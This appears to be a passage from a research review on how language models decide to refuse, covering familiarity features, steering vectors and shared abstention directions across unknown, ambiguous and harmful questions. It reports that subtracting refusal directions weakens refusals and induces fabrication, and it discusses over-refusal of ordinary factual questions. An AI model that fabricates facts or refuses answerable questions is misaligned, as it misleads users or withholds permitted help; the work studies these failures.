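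### Familiar names and the decision to answer

Experiments on activations show that familiarity influences refusals. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. The labels came from the model's own answers, as in refusal-aware tuning.

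They then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation vector into a small number of active components, each with its own direction. Across all four types of entity, some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the unknown-name components responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

To test whether the model uses these signals, they changed the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ while the model processed the question:

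$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}.$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction of one component and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Pushing towards "unknown" made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Pushing towards "known" made it make up facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.

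The autoencoders had learned these directions from the pretrained model, before any chat training, so fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal. The effects were weaker in the two larger models tested. The pushes were about twice as long as the activation vectors, so they are better evidence of what the signal can do than of how much it does in normal use.

Researchers at Anthropic found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. Features that respond to familiar people and topics suppress this group, so the model answers. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined to answer because the name was unfamiliar. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model named a sport apparently at random.

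The same circuit can explain a fabrication. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had partly activated the familiarity features, which suppressed the refusal even though the model had no correct title to give. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. But activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make it refuse the question about Michael Jordan, so the circuit they found is only part of the mechanism.

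Familiarity with a name is therefore an imperfect guide to whether the model knows a particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues also found components related to uncertainty about the answer. On questions that Gemma 2B answered rather than refused, the best of these components separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, so the model gave wrong answers even though its internal state carried some information about which ones were wrong.

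### Different reasons for abstaining share a signal

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons for abstaining in Qwen3-4B: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. For each reason, they wrote pairs of questions that differ as little as possible, such as who wrote *Starlight Reverie* and who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. They averaged the activations for each side of 64 pairs and subtracted one average from the other to get an abstention direction.

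Adding a direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions of the same length had no clear effect, so the change didn't come just from disturbing the model. Directions for one kind of question also affected answers to other kinds. For example, subtracting the direction for harmful requests led the model to invent an actress when asked who played a fictional character, though it had previously expressed uncertainty.

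The directions overlap only partly. The cosine similarity was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harmful requests, 0.16 between missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harmful requests. A random direction would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so even these small overlaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger overlap between refusals for missing knowledge and refusals for safety than Itai and colleagues did, peaking at 0.70 to 0.79. It studied three other models, each in its original form and after training with CRaFT followed by safety training. The overlap was slightly higher in the original models than in the trained ones, so CRaFT didn't create it. Son, Kim and colleagues kept only sets of prompts on which all six versions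 refused and answered as intended. Itai and colleagues chose their pairs by the content of the questions, so their directions may reflect the reason for abstaining more than the refusal itself.

Son and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise one kind of refusal from the model's activations and tested them on the other. Classifiers trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. They propose that a signal common to both kinds first triggers the refusal, and the model's last layers then determine the reason. If so, training a model to say "I don't know" could change how it handles harmful requests, and safety training could make it refuse too many ordinary factual questions. Both studies represented missing knowledge mainly with fictional or non-existent things,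 so neither shows whether the model treats real facts it hasn't learned the same way.

### What this means for labels from the model's own answers

A probe that predicts wrong answers shows that the activations contain information about them, but the model may not use that information when it answers or refuses. Researchers can test this by changing the activations along one direction while keeping the prompt the same. If the model switches from answering to refusing, that direction can influence refusal. Removing the direction tests whether normal refusals depend on it.

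Neither test shows that the direction represents missing knowledge. In Itai and colleagues' experiments, adding an abstention direction also made the model refuse more answerable questions. A stricter cutoff would have the same effect, even if the model got no better at telling which questions it could answer. Honesty training may similarly strengthen the link between signals the model already has and the response "I don't know". This would fit the finding that TruthRL was no better than a good filter at choosing which answers to withhold at matched coverage.

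Even correct labels from the model's own answers can teach the wrong rule, because the model can learn to rely on any signal that predicts the label. If most of the questions labelled unknown mention obscure names, the model can fit the labels by refusing whenever a name is unfamiliar. It would then fabricate facts about famous people and refuse questions it could answer about obscure ones. Such shortcuts may contribute to the uneven results of R-Tuning and GeoDe on new sets of questions. Liang and colleagues likewise describe refusals learned by supervised fine-tuning as brittle when the wording or type of question changes.

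Developers could make these shortcuts less useful by choosing training questions in pairs. For example, a model that reliably identifies the actor who played Han Solo in the first film but not the title of the spin-off would learn to answer one question and decline the other. Han Solo's name is equally familiar in both questions, so its familiarity can't predict the target. Developers could also include each question with and without an invitation to abstain, keeping the target the same, so that the invitation can't predict it either. But if the model has no better signal to learn from, pairs like the Han Solo questions would recreate the conflict that Zhu, Ma and colleagues blamed for over-refusal, in which nearly identical activations have opposite targets.
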